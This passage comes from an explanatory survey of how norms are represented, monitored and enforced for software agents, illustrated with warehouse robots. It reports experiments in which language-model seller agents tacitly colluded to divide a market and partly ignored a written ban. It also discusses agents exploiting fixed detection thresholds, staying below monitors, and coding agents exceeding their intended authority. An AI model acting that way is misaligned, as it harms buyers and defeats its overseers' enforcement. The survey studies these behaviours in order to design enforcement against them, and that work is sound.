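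Input/output logic, developed from about 2000, does not use ideal worlds. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) explains that the logic treats a norm as a pair (a, x), read as "if input a, then output x". The pair is neither true nor false. If p means a priority robot is waiting, the aisle norms are (p, c), (c, ¬w) and (¬c, w). The input is what has happened, namely p and ¬c.

If the program applied all three pairs and fed the outputs back in, it would again get both w and ¬w. So it looks for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. R has already failed to clear the aisle, so the program drops the pair (p, c). Nothing then supports ¬w, and the remaining output is w, so R must send the warning. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) describes this as the standard approach, in which the contrary-to-duty norm takes priority and the original obligation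 is removed.

This specifies what R should do next, but the output no longer contains the duty that R broke. An operator who wants to collect the 10 points has to store the violation separately.

#### Breaches and exceptions

Defeasible logics allow a general rule to hold until a stronger rule defeats it. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use one in which a rule consists of a name, some premises and a conclusion that may carry the label [O] for obligation, [F] for prohibition or [P] for permission. The operator could use it to add the exception for breakdowns that the fixed law lacked:

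$$r_1:\ \text{inAisle}(X),\ \text{priorityWaiting} \Rightarrow [O]\ \text{leave}(X)$$
$$r_2:\ \text{inAisle}(X),\ \text{exitsBlocked} \Rightarrow [P]\ \neg\text{leave}(X)$$

A separate list states which rule wins when two conflict, here $r_2$ over $r_1$. To prove that R must leave, the program needs a rule with that conclusion whose premises hold. It must also show, for every rule with the opposite conclusion, that the rule's premises fail or that a stronger rule overrides it. R has no duty to leave when the exits are blocked, because $r_2$ then applies and overrides $r_1$. If an exit is open, $r_2$ does not apply, so R must leave.

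A robot trapped by a breakdown and a robot that dawdled may both be in the aisle at step 121, but only the second has done wrong, so it must warn the others and owes 10 points. Many systems for reasoning with exceptions let a more specific rule override a more general one. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that this can make violations hard to recognise. "A robot that has not cleared the aisle must warn the others" is more specific than "a robot must clear the aisle". If it overrode that rule, the duty to clear the aisle would be cancelled, and the robot that dawdled would no longer have broken a rule. Designers therefore have to mark which rules are exceptions and which are responses to a breach.

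### Permission, power and ability

Van Binsbergen and colleagues distinguish permission, institutional power and physical ability, as the charging-point examples did earlier. Software agents can also have one without the others. Suppose a company gives a coding agent, a program that writes and changes software, a password for publishing code. The company forbids it to publish code that a person has not reviewed, so the agent is able to publish unreviewed code but not permitted to. If customers are entitled to treat whatever appears under the agent's account as an official release, the agent also has the institutional power to release software. If the company withdraws this authority but forgets to change the password, the agent can still publish code, but it has neither the permission to do so nor the power to make an official release.

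Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, raise this problem for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They point to the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face platform, and note that agents authorised to use tools for a task may combine the effects of those tools to do more than the designers intended. The opposite mismatch also occurs, when an agent receives a task without the connections it needs.

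One approach models a system in two layers. The operational layer is a Petri net, a diagram in which actions use up tokens in some places and put tokens in others, so an agent can act only while the right tokens are there. The institutional layer lists each agent's current powers and duties, and rules update the list whenever someone acts. A designer can trace every combination of states the two layers can reach and look for powers an agent can no longer exercise, duties it can no longer fulfil, and actions it can take without an institutional power to do so.

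Their worked example is a sale, not a coding task. An owner hands goods to a broker, who has the power to sell them, and a creditor may seize the goods if the broker goes bankrupt. Three things can go wrong even if everyone behaves:

- The broker sells the goods but keeps the power to sell them.
- The broker goes bankrupt and loses the power to sell, but still has the goods and can sell them anyway.
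- The creditor seizes the goods after the owner has told the broker to sell, so the broker has a duty that it cannot fulfil.

Marino and colleagues prove that changing the rules in this model never changes what the agents can do. A designer who wants to remove the bankrupt broker's ability to sell therefore has to change the process itself, but can cancel a duty that has become impossible by changing the rules. They reject repairs that grant extra powers or abilities without a separate reason, because such repairs might only hide the original mistake.

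The same division applies to the charging point. If the operator bars A from booking but the booking system still accepts A's requests, the operator has to change the system, because adding another rule won't help. If the charger burns out during A's slot, the operator should cancel the reservation and the duties that came with it.

However, the model leaves out permission, so it would not flag the second booking, which was valid but forbidden. Marino and colleagues also repaired their example by hand and left efficient ways of checking larger systems to future work.

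### BOID: weighing duties against other aims

None of these records makes a robot act. Many agent designs base decisions on beliefs about the world, desires, and intentions, which are commitments from earlier decisions. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adds obligations. It represents each of the four as a set of if-then rules, so a delivery robot can have "desires" without having feelings.

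Suppose R is collecting items from a shelf in the aisle and needs another 30 steps when P arrives. R has these rules:

- **Beliefs:** if R leaves in time, it does not finish the job. If it finishes the job, it does not leave in time.
- **Obligations:** if a priority robot is waiting, leave in time. If R does not leave in time, send a warning.
- **Desires:** finish the job.
- **Intentions:** none yet.

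The program starts with a set of observations, which no rule can override, and adds conclusions to it one by one. It can use a rule only if the rule's condition is already in the set and its conclusion does not contradict anything there. If several rules qualify, it uses the one with the highest priority. After each addition, it returns to the belief rules to work out the consequences. When it has nothing left to add, a planner turns the set into actions.

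With the order beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the observations that R is in the aisle and that a priority robot is waiting.
2. It tries the belief rules, but neither applies, because the set does not yet include leaving or finishing.
3. It applies the obligation to leave and adds "R leaves in time".
4. It returns to the beliefs and adds "R does not finish the job".
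5. It skips the rule about warnings, because R is leaving, and the desire to finish, which contradicts step 4.
6. The planner sends R out of the aisle.

The owner can make the robot selfish by moving desires ahead of obligations. The program then adds "R finishes the job" first, and the beliefs add "R does not leave in time". This blocks the duty to leave but triggers the duty to warn. R stays at the shelf but still broadcasts that the aisle is blocked, because none of its desires conflict with sending a warning.

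R would also stay in the aisle if it had already committed itself to finishing the job and ranked beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. Broersen and colleagues call such an agent "social" because its obligations outrank its desires, but it still breaks the rule. An operator who wants robots to leave the aisle needs their owners to rank obligations above both desires and intentions. Robots with that ranking are less stable, because they may drop their plans whenever a new duty comes up.

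Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider only the six in which beliefs come first. If desires or obligations outranked beliefs, the agent would engage in wishful thinking. R, for example, might plan to leave through an exit it believes is blocked.

They tried out the orders in a small prototype. In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference, wants a good hotel and must not spend too much, but a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent ended up in a cheap hotel when obligations came ahead of desires, but not when that order was reversed. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed on small examples, but gives little evidence of how it would perform with thousands of rules.

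Other designs don't need to set priorities between goals and norms. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes NoA, whose agents always comply with norms because they have no goals of their own that could conflict with them. That might suit an operator who owned all the robots, but the owners in this warehouse bought their robots to make deliveries, and that goal could conflict with norms.

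### When norms conflict

A robot that ranks its obligations first still has a problem if they conflict. Olson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two norms treat the same behaviour differently, such as "robots may enter the bay" and "robots may not enter the bay". In an indirect conflict, one norm covers a special case of the other, as with "repair robots may enter the bay" and "no robot may enter the bay". In an intersecting conflict, the norms only partly overlap, as with "repair robots may go anywhere" and "no robot may enter the bay".

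Lawyers have long used three rules to resolve conflicts between norms: a later norm overrides an earlier one, a specific norm overrides a general one, and a norm from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority. These rules can themselves conflict. Suppose the operator announces on Monday that repair robots may enter the bay, and on Tuesday that no robot may. Following the later norm keeps the repair robots out, but following the more specific one lets them in.

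Olson and colleagues combine time and scope, and settle this case in favour of caution:

- A later, narrower permission creates an exception to an earlier prohibition.
- A later prohibition that covers everything an earlier permission allowed cancels that permission, so the repair robots have to stay out.
- A prohibition that is narrower than a permission, or only partly overlaps with it, wins wherever both apply, whichever came first.

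They prove that these rules never make the same behaviour both permitted and forbidden in the same situation. The result may still not be what the speaker meant. For example, the operator may have had only delivery robots in mind on Tuesday. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they can only estimate someone's beliefs from what that person says.

Their method also treats every obligation as a permission. Their agent checks a plan against the norms before carrying it out, but it never makes a plan in order to comply with one. This is enough to keep a robot out of the loading bay, but it would not make a robot leave the aisle.

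Two duties can also conflict when neither is newer or narrower than the other. If R has dropped a load of glass, it may have a duty to guard the glass until a person arrives and a duty to leave the aisle for P. In the logic that Horner and colleagues use, a program can prove neither duty unless someone has ranked them, so R would have no instruction. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) argues that this sceptical approach withholds too many viable obligations, and that reasoning about norms has to be "credulous". Credulous reasoning accepts one consistent set of duties even if another set is equally consistent.

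When rules tie, the fuller version of BOID builds a complete set of conclusions for each choice, one in which R guards the glass and one in which it leaves, and then selects a set. This matters because some disadvantages of a choice appear only later. If R stays, for instance, it must also send a warning that diverts every other robot on the floor. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select a set, including at random, and admit that all of them have drawbacks.

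### Writing, computing and ranking the norms

Someone has to write the records, which is manageable for a warehouse with four rules but not for robots and programs that must follow whole legal codes. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can turn only four or five pages of law a day into formal rules, and that the work carries a serious risk of burnout.

They tested whether language models could write such rules from part of an Australian consumer code on how telecoms companies must handle complaints. Experts had written 52 rules for comparison. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other sections of the code produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert rule in both premises and conclusion. OpenAI's o3, without extra training, produced 57 rules, of which 36 also matched. In every setup, the models correctly labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A common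 mistake was to give a rule too many premises, too few, or the wrong ones. Current models may well do better than these older ones.

The scores are hard to interpret because the experts' version is not the only right one. Some of the rules marked wrong were valid readings of the code that the experts had left out. Horner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalised the same provisions of Australian copyright law. They agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules at first, and of between 26% and 53% after they settled on a common vocabulary. Two owners who each formalise the operator's rulebook could therefore have robots that follow different norms.

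Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) added more checks in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*. One language-model agent drafted a scenario, facts and formal rules for an article of the EU's data protection law, and four others scored the draft. From the 400 drafts that passed, human reviewers picked 120 that looked clear and sorted them into good and bad. A legal expert then reviewed the results. The models did well when a right depended on a list of explicit conditions, such as the right to move one's data to another company. They did badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions, failures to act, and rules that apply differently to different roles.

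In one case, an employer hired a health provider to examine its staff, and an exception in the law let the provider process their medical data. The formal rules attached this exception to the whole health programme instead of to the provider, which implied that the employer's personnel department could use the data too. The rules were consistent and ran without errors, so automated checks could not reliably catch the mistake. A similar mistake in the warehouse would be a rule that lets any robot into the loading bay during repairs, when the operator meant to admit only the repair robot. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people still have to check the results.

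A language model can also reason about the text directly, without formal rules, which *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents as a promising alternative. However, it is then harder to guarantee that the reasoning is correct. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o made no mistakes on several basic patterns of deontic inference but scored only 40% on problems based on a well-known paradox. The paradox is that, in standard deontic logic, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, which most people find absurd. GPT-4o's score on these problems rose to 100% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

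Computation is another obstacle. If there are ten independent ties, each between two rules, BOID has to build 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete sets before it can choose. Ten robots that can each be in 100 places have up to 10²⁰ possible arrangements, far too many to trace one by one, as Marino and colleagues do with their broker. Broersen and colleagues let the agent stop when it runs out of resources, but a robot that stops early may never reach the duties at the bottom of its order. Simpler logics and narrower tasks help. Van Binsbergen and colleagues report 11 software systems that use eFLINT to reason about compliance, including one in regular use with an industrial partner.

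The priority order is the hardest part to justify. A robot that always puts obligations first will abandon a delivery worth 1,000 points to save another robot a single step. Broersen and colleagues suggest attaching gains and losses to individual rules, but someone would have to set those numbers as well. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) present BOID*, a successor to BOID that makes explicit how an agent reasons when it adopts and ranks goals. This would let an owner see why their robot stayed in the aisle. Alternatively, a robot can use reinforcement learning to learn the trade-offs from experience, within limits set by formal norms.

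In a warehouse with several owners, though, each owner sets its own robot's priorities and has a commercial reason to put deliveries first. The operator cannot inspect those priorities, so it has to judge the robots by their behavior.

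## Monitoring and enforcing norms in a shared system

The warehouse operator controls the floor, the charging point and the booking system, so it can block some actions there, record others, and fine owners whose robots break the rules. These controls are outside the robot, so one system can cover programmed robots, robots that learned their behaviour, and agents that run on language models.

### When violation should stay possible

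Where regimentation is available, it avoids the work of enforcement. If the booking system refuses a robot's second booking in a shift, nobody has to detect or fine a violation. But designers also have reasons to leave violations possible.

A rule may be wrong for a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose a shelf collapses and a robot can avoid hitting a worker only by swerving into the loading bay. A gate would stop the robot, whereas a fine would let it through and the operator could cancel the fine afterwards. Violations are also informative, as they were for IRON. An operator who collects many fines for an action that never does harm may relax the rule.

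Sometimes agents break a norm without taking any single action that could be blocked. Two sellers may each lawfully choose to sell mostly one product, but if they keep it up for months, they may have divided the market between them. There is also no single action to block when an agent fails in a duty such as leaving the aisle.

Regimentation makes more sense when a violation could do irreversible harm and the system can recognise it beforehand. The operator might therefore still put a gate across the loading bay, with an emergency release for cases like the falling shelf. In *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) call monitoring fundamental in systems that cannot prevent every violation, because somebody has to notice the violations that remain possible.

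### An electronic institution step by step

In the early 2000s, researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona built software to run shared systems for agents with different owners. They called such a system an electronic institution and modelled it on institutions like auction houses. The agents communicate only through the institution, which checks each message against its rules.

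*Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes the tools. A designer draws up the rules in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, tests them in a simulator, and runs them on a program called AMELI. For the charging point, the designer would begin by defining roles. Delivery robots hold an external role, which any owner's robot can take. The booking clerk, a program that belongs to the operator, holds an internal role, which no outside agent can take.

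The designer then defines the permitted messages and arranges them into scenes, which are conversations with a fixed structure. Each message has a type (such as a request or a promise), a sender, a receiver, content and a time. A scene is a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the message or time limit that moves the conversation to the next state. Finally, the designer writes norms that define which messages create duties.

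A booking would then run like this:

1. Robot A enters as a delivery robot, joins the booking scene and requests the nine o'clock slot.
2. AMELI checks the request against the arrows that leave the scene's current state, and against any conditions on them, here that the slot is free. It passes the request on.
3. The clerk confirms. The scene moves to the state "booked", and AMELI stores A's name and the slot.
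4. The confirmation triggers a norm that A must send a "release" message when the slot ends. AMELI adds this to its list of pending duties.
5. Robot B requests the same slot. No arrow permits this, so AMELI filters the message out.
6. If A sends the release message on time, AMELI deletes the duty. If the clerk announces the end of the slot and A has not released it, a second norm gives A a duty to pay 10 points.

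In the notation of Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, the second norm would look roughly like this:

$$\text{done}(\text{charging}, \text{slotOver}(A)) \wedge \neg\,\text{done}(\text{charging}, \text{release}(A)) \rightarrow \text{obl}(A, \text{pay}(10))$$

AMELI blocks messages that break the rules, but it doesn't stop A from overstaying at the charger. A robot that ignores its duty to release the charger might also ignore its duty to pay. In the auction house that Arcos and colleagues use as their model, the auctioneer charges the buyer directly. The operator could likewise take a deposit from every owner and deduct the 10 points itself.

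AMELI can run any rulebook written in ISLANDER. Esteva and colleagues use it for a market where both buyers and sellers submit prices, and a condition on one arrow lets buyers accept only the lowest offer. However, an electronic institution acts only on messages. If B rolls onto the charger without sending a message, AMELI has nothing to check. To detect this, the operator would need a sensor on the charger and a program that reports its readings to the institution.

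### How a confirmed booking becomes a right

The clerk's confirmation has an effect only if some rule gives it one. Philosophers, following John Searle, write such constitutive norms as "X counts as Y in context C". In the warehouse, a "confirmed" message from the clerk (X) counts as a reservation (Y) in the live booking system (C). A further rule gives the holder of a reservation a claim against the other robots. The same message sent during a software test creates no claim, because the context is different.

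Auctions work similarly. In an example from Arcos and colleagues, raising a hand while a good is on offer counts as accepting the bid, and doing anything else counts as a silent "no".

A robot cannot violate a counts-as rule. If B sends itself a "confirmed" message, it may break a rule against forgery, but under the counts-as rule it just has no reservation. The designer can therefore make an action void instead of blocking it or fining the robot. When a robot tries to make a second booking in one shift, the system could refuse the message, accept it but treat it as void, or treat the booking as valid and fine the robot. The last option lets other robots rely on any confirmation they see without checking how often its holder has already booked.

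Counts-as rules also connect sensor readings to norms. For example, with the rule "Two readings in a row inside the painted line count as entering the bay", a monitor can detect entry from the sensor readings.

### What monitors can and cannot see

Some monitors check the state of the system, such as whether a robot is in the bay. Others record actions or whole sequences of events. Monitoring the aisle duty requires such a record, because compliance depends on when the priority robot arrived and when the other robot left.

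Dastani and colleagues also distinguish a central monitor from a group of monitors that share observations. Suppose there is a camera at each end of the aisle. The west camera records robot R leaving and the east camera records priority robot P arriving, so neither recording alone is enough to establish a violation. The cameras' clocks must also agree. If one clock is five steps ahead, a robot that left after 18 steps can appear to have taken 23 and missed its deadline.

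Some monitors are accurate but cover only part of what happens, while others make mistakes. A clean camera that covers half the bay misses violations in the other half but produces no false accusations. A dirty one may misread R's number as B's. Even with accurate monitors, the operator can be unsure what happened. The two aisle cameras do not show the inside, so the operator cannot tell whether a late robot dawdled or was trapped by a breakdown. The operator must either fine every late robot unless its owner proves that the exits were blocked, or fine only when there is evidence of dawdling.

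Computer security offers two ways to search for violations. A program can look for patterns known from earlier attacks, but this misses new kinds of attack. It can instead flag departures from normal behaviour, which may catch new attacks but also flags harmless behaviour, such as a new owner's robot taking unusual routes.

### How large a sanction must be

A self-interested robot breaks a rule if it expects to come out ahead. If G is its gain, p the probability that the operator detects and sanctions the violation, and S the size of the sanction, it complies when

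$$pS > G$$

The short cut through the loading bay gains a robot 6 points. If the operator catches 30% of violations, the fine must exceed 6/0.3, or 20 points, to deter the robot. With a fine of 25, the robot loses an average of 7.5 points in fines per short cut, more than the 6 it gains, so it should go around.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler condition, that the sanction must exceed the largest gain from deviating. This is enough only if every violation is sanctioned. If the robot gains 6 points by deviating, a fine of 7 meets the condition, but at 30% detection the robot loses only 2.1 points on average and still comes out 3.9 ahead. A companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), includes the probability of detection and uses the discounted value of the sanction.

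Discounting weakens fines that arrive late. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the short cut is worth about 3.1 points, but a fine 20 steps after the robot sets off counts for only 12% of its face value, so it would have to exceed about 84 points to deter the robot. The operator may also be limited in how much it can collect. If each owner's deposit is 15 points, the fine can't be larger than that, and the operator has to catch more than 40% of violations instead.

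Monitors also accuse robots that did nothing wrong. If q is the probability that a compliant robot gets a fine, complying costs qS on average, and the condition becomes

$$(p - q)\,S > G$$

With a gain of 6 and detection at 0.3, the numbers are as follows.

| Chance of a false fine (q) | Fine must exceed | Average cost to a compliant robot per trip at that fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 1.2 |
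| 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 12 |

In the last row, a compliant robot loses more to false fines than the 10 points it loses on the detour, so its owner may well take it elsewhere. Fines of any size fail to deter violations if compliant robots are as likely to be fined as violators.

False fines can also outnumber correct ones. Suppose 5 trips in 100 go through the bay and q is 0.1. On average, the operator correctly fines 1.5 of those 5 trips and wrongly fines 9.5 of the other 95, so about 86% of its fines are false. If the fines make violations rarer, that share rises.

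This makes it worth missing more violations in order to fine fewer honest robots. Suppose the operator requires two cameras to agree, which lowers p from 0.3 to 0.2 and q from 0.1 to 0.01. The fine must then exceed about 32 points instead of 30, but honest robots lose about 0.3 points per trip instead of 3.

### Identity and attribution

The operator cannot collect a fine until it knows which robot broke the rule and who must pay. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities, so someone has to link them to a person or company. The paper calls this identity binding and compares it to the registries that link cars to drivers through number plates. It also proposes agent IDs, which would identify each running copy of an agent, because copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently.

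Sanctions are weak without reliable identities. If an excluded robot can return under a new name for 5 points, its owner loses no more than 5 points from the exclusion. Fake identities are already a problem online. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from multiple fake accounts. An agent could also split a harmful task among sub-agents so that each part looks innocent, and IDs could link the sub-agents' activities back to the agent that created them.

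IDs also have drawbacks. Collecting identities threatens privacy and can discourage whistleblowers, so Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the information and reveal it only when necessary. Thieves can steal IDs, and then the wrong owner is fined. Ruan (2026) reports in *Governance by Design* that a breach at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million tokens that agents use for access.

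Certificates of an agent's properties are only as reliable as the body that issues them. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than other sites.

Identifying the robots may still not settle who caused a problem. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) divides responsibility by asking whether an event would still have happened if only some of the agents could have influenced it. The method averages the difference each agent makes when it joins every possible group of the others. If a jam happens only when both R and B stop, each gets half the responsibility, and a third robot stuck behind them gets none.

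### Institutional AI and sellers that divide a market

Pierucci and colleagues apply the idea of an electronic institution, found in earlier work such as ISLANDER and AMELI, to language-model agents. They argue that neither training nor written instructions can guarantee compliance, because a capable agent may override them when they conflict with its goals. Their approach therefore imposes consequences for violations from outside the agent.

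A public file, the manifest, states the rules and sanctions. A program called the Oracle checks public data for violations, and another, the Controller, imposes the sanctions. Each agent has a standing, such as active or suspended, and a "governance graph" shows which events change it.

The simplest graph has only those two standings and needs about three settings, but it treats a minor slip like a serious offence. Adding a warning raises the number of settings to about nine, and adding fines too, with separate ways back to good standing, raises it to at least 18. A graph with more standings allows more proportionate responses, but it is harder to calibrate and harder for agents to understand.

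Pierucci and colleagues claim that this approach scales well. Checking whether 100 agents behave well together means examining 4,950 pairs, whereas designers can verify the graph once and then track each agent's standing. But the approach scales only if the Oracle can still detect violations as the number of agents grows, and a test for collusion between two sellers may not work for thirty.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the proposal on pairs of language-model sellers. In each round, the two sellers decide how much to make of two products, and each product's price falls as total output rises. The sellers cannot talk to each other, but they see up to 30 rounds of market history and keep notes. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that sellers in this game divide the market without being told to collude, each taking over one product.

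The experiment measured how far each firm specialised in one product and how concentrated each product's market was. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, so it is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and about 0.89 if they sell 80 and 5 units. The experiment compared both measures with the levels that competing firms would reach at the same costs, and each run received a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

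In one condition, sellers had no rules about collusion. In a second, their prompts banned it. In the third, sellers faced an Oracle and a Controller, and received a notice each round about their standing, the penalties and how to recover. Violations there brought a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspension. If detection were certain, the 35% fine would cancel the gain from collusion unless collusion raised profits by more than about 54%.

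The sellers ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each pairing.

| Condition | Mean collusion score | Runs with severe collusion | Mean total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. The written ban had mixed effects, lowering the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok sellers but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini sellers. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the threat of penalties alone did not make the sellers comply.

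This is good evidence that enforcement changed the sellers' behaviour, but weaker evidence that fines were the reason. The sellers under enforced rules also got fresh feedback every round, while those with a written ban saw the same text throughout. A fourth group that got this feedback but no fines would help separate the two effects.

It is also unclear how much buyers gained. The collusion score uses the same measures that trigger sanctions, so sellers could have learned to avoid the triggers without competing much harder. Sellers' lower profits don't show how much buyers gained either, because they partly reflect the fines. The study used lightweight models from 2025, and stronger models might follow a written ban more reliably or be better at finding gaps in the enforcement.

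### Central failure, authority and evasion

If all bookings go through one program, a crash stops every booking, and anyone who takes control of the program can fine anyone they like. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' Controller keeps a log that nobody can alter afterwards. Owners can use the log to check a sanction, but it doesn't keep the system running if the Controller crashes.

Alqithami spreads the monitoring across the network instead. In 87,480 simulated runs, this reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96% of the set-ups, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The median reduction was 11.9%, which would lower a 20% share to about 17.6%. When some agents were hostile, detection took a median of 71 steps, too long for a 20-step deadline. The framework can also change an agent's policy directly, which competing owners would be unlikely to allow. In theory, it guarantees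 only that the long-run share of compromised interactions stays below 100% if the loss from interventions exceeds an attacker's gain.

Another objection is that whoever runs the system also writes the rules. An operator that keeps the fines profits even from false accusations. Owners can read the rules in a public manifest before they join, but they have no say in writing them. The operator could pay the fines to the robots harmed by a violation and let an outsider hear appeals, or the agents could vote on the rules.

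All these remedies assume that somebody controls entry. Arcos and colleagues limit their electronic institutions to agents willing to accept common conventions. On the open internet, agents can often meet without an operator. Ruan examined OpenClaw, a network of independently run AI agents, using a checklist of 64 functions derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory. In public evidence, Ruan found infrastructure for at most 19% of the functions and almost no active governance. The exact figure depends on yes-or-no judgements and on whether Parsons's theory suits software, but having nobody to impose a sanction is a more basic problem than how large the fine is.

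Agents may also adapt to the monitor. In the experiment with sellers, a firm could earn relief from its fines only if market concentration was at most 0.65, but in a market of two firms, that limit still allows one of them a 77% share. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may exploit fixed thresholds, and propose searching for loopholes and revising the manifest. An operator could inspect at random, so that robots cannot learn where the cameras are. Keeping the thresholds secret would make them harder to exploit, but it would also make it harder for honest owners to know what the rules require.

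Alqithami's threat model includes agents that stay just below the detection threshold and agents that collude to trigger false alarms. In the warehouse, a robot might nudge a rival over the painted line so that the rival gets the fine. The operator could respond by requiring a second piece of evidence, such as a record of whether the rival's motors were running when it crossed the line. This would work better than raising fines, which would make the trick more damaging.

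## Reinforcement learning under norms stated in advance

A robot trained only to minimize its step count learns to cut through the loading bay, even if the operator forbids it. The operator can fine the robot's owner afterwards, but the owner can also build the ban into training, so that the robot starts work with a policy that avoids the bay. Only norms that someone has written down can be built in this way. The designer can put the norm into the reward, restrict the policies the robot may choose from, or add a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out.

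### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method is to subtract points whenever the robot breaks the rule in training. The designer supplies a test for violations and the size of the penalty, and the robot learns as before. In a simulator the test can catch every violation, so the penalty only has to exceed what the robot gains by breaking the rule. An operator who fines robots also has to allow for violations that go undetected.

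Leaving discounting aside, the short cut costs 4 points plus the penalty, and the detour costs 1 point per step.

| Penalty for entering the bay | Detour of 10 steps | Detour of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Crosses (9 points against 10) | Crosses (9 against 20) |
| 7 | Goes around (10 against 11) | Crosses (11 against 20) |
| 17 | Goes around (10 against 21) | Goes around (20 against 21) |

A penalty of 7 works only while the detour is shorter than 11 steps. If the operator stores pallets in the corridor and the detour grows to 20 steps, a robot that is still learning starts crossing again, even though the people in the bay are in as much danger as before.

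A penalty of 1,000 would outweigh any detour in the building, but it can also make the robot take a longer route when the shortest one is legal. Suppose the shortest legal route runs along the edge of the bay, and the robot has a 1% chance of skidding over the line there. On that route it loses an average of 10 points per trip to the penalty, so it will take up to 9 extra steps to keep away from the line.

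Penalizing violations in the reward does not guarantee that a robot will follow the rule. Even a robot that finds the best policy for the combined reward will break the rule whenever doing so increases that reward. It also has to enter the forbidden bay during training to learn that it loses points for doing so, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real floor.

### Limits on violations

A designer can also cap violations instead of pricing them. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the one-agent version of a Markov game.) The robot looks for the policy π that solves

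$$\max_{\pi} V_\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_\pi \le d$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the expected total reward and $C_\pi$ is the expected number of times the robot enters the bay per trip. The designer supplies the limit d. If d is 0, the robot goes around whether the detour takes 10 steps or 20. If d is 0.1, it may cross the bay on one trip in ten.

Many algorithms solve this problem by automatically raising a penalty while the robot exceeds the limit and lowering the penalty when the robot is below it. In the loading bay, the penalty would rise above 6, and above 16 once the detour had grown. The limit applies to the finished policy's average, so the robot may exceed it many times while it learns.

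Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replace the numerical limit with a logical formula about probability and time. An example is "with a probability of at least 0.85, the robot stays out of the bay until it has delivered". Their algorithm takes the formula and a complete MDP, including the probability of every outcome of every action, and proceeds as follows:

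1. It finds a starting policy that satisfies the formula.
2. At one state, it works out the probability of compliance for each action, assuming that the robot follows the current policy afterwards.
3. It discards the actions for which this probability is below 0.85.
4. Of the remaining actions, it adopts the one with the highest expected reward, if that improves on the current one.
5. It moves to the next state, and stops when a full round changes nothing.

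Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and cannot be improved by any single permitted change of action. It can still miss a better policy if reaching it takes two changes at once. On a problem with four states, the algorithm found the best policy. On a six-state grid, where the robot needed at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without touching a hazard, it got stuck at a worse one. Random exploration helped, but even at the best setting only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. Both problems were small enough for the researchers to check the answer by listing every possible policy.

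The proof also seems to have a gap. As published, step 3 uses the probability of compliance from the state being considered, not from the start of the trip. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of skidding into the bay on its first move and is safe after that, so its probability of complying is 0.9. If it later switches to a more rewarding action with a 0.85 chance of staying out of the bay, the action passes the test, but the probability for the whole trip falls to 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. Checking the probability from the starting state after each change would close the gap.

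### Shields

A shield checks a robot's actions as it runs and blocks or replaces any that would break a stated rule. Alshiekh and colleagues developed the idea for reinforcement learning in 2018. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* describes how a program builds the shield from a simplified model of the environment and from rules written in temporal logic, which can express that something holds always, eventually, or until something else happens.

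The program works backwards from the violations. It marks every state in which the robot is breaking the rule, then every state from which the robot, whatever it does, could end up in a marked one, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. If a robot at full speed needs two squares to brake, it cannot stop in time from the square next to the bay, so the program marks that combination of place and speed. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state.

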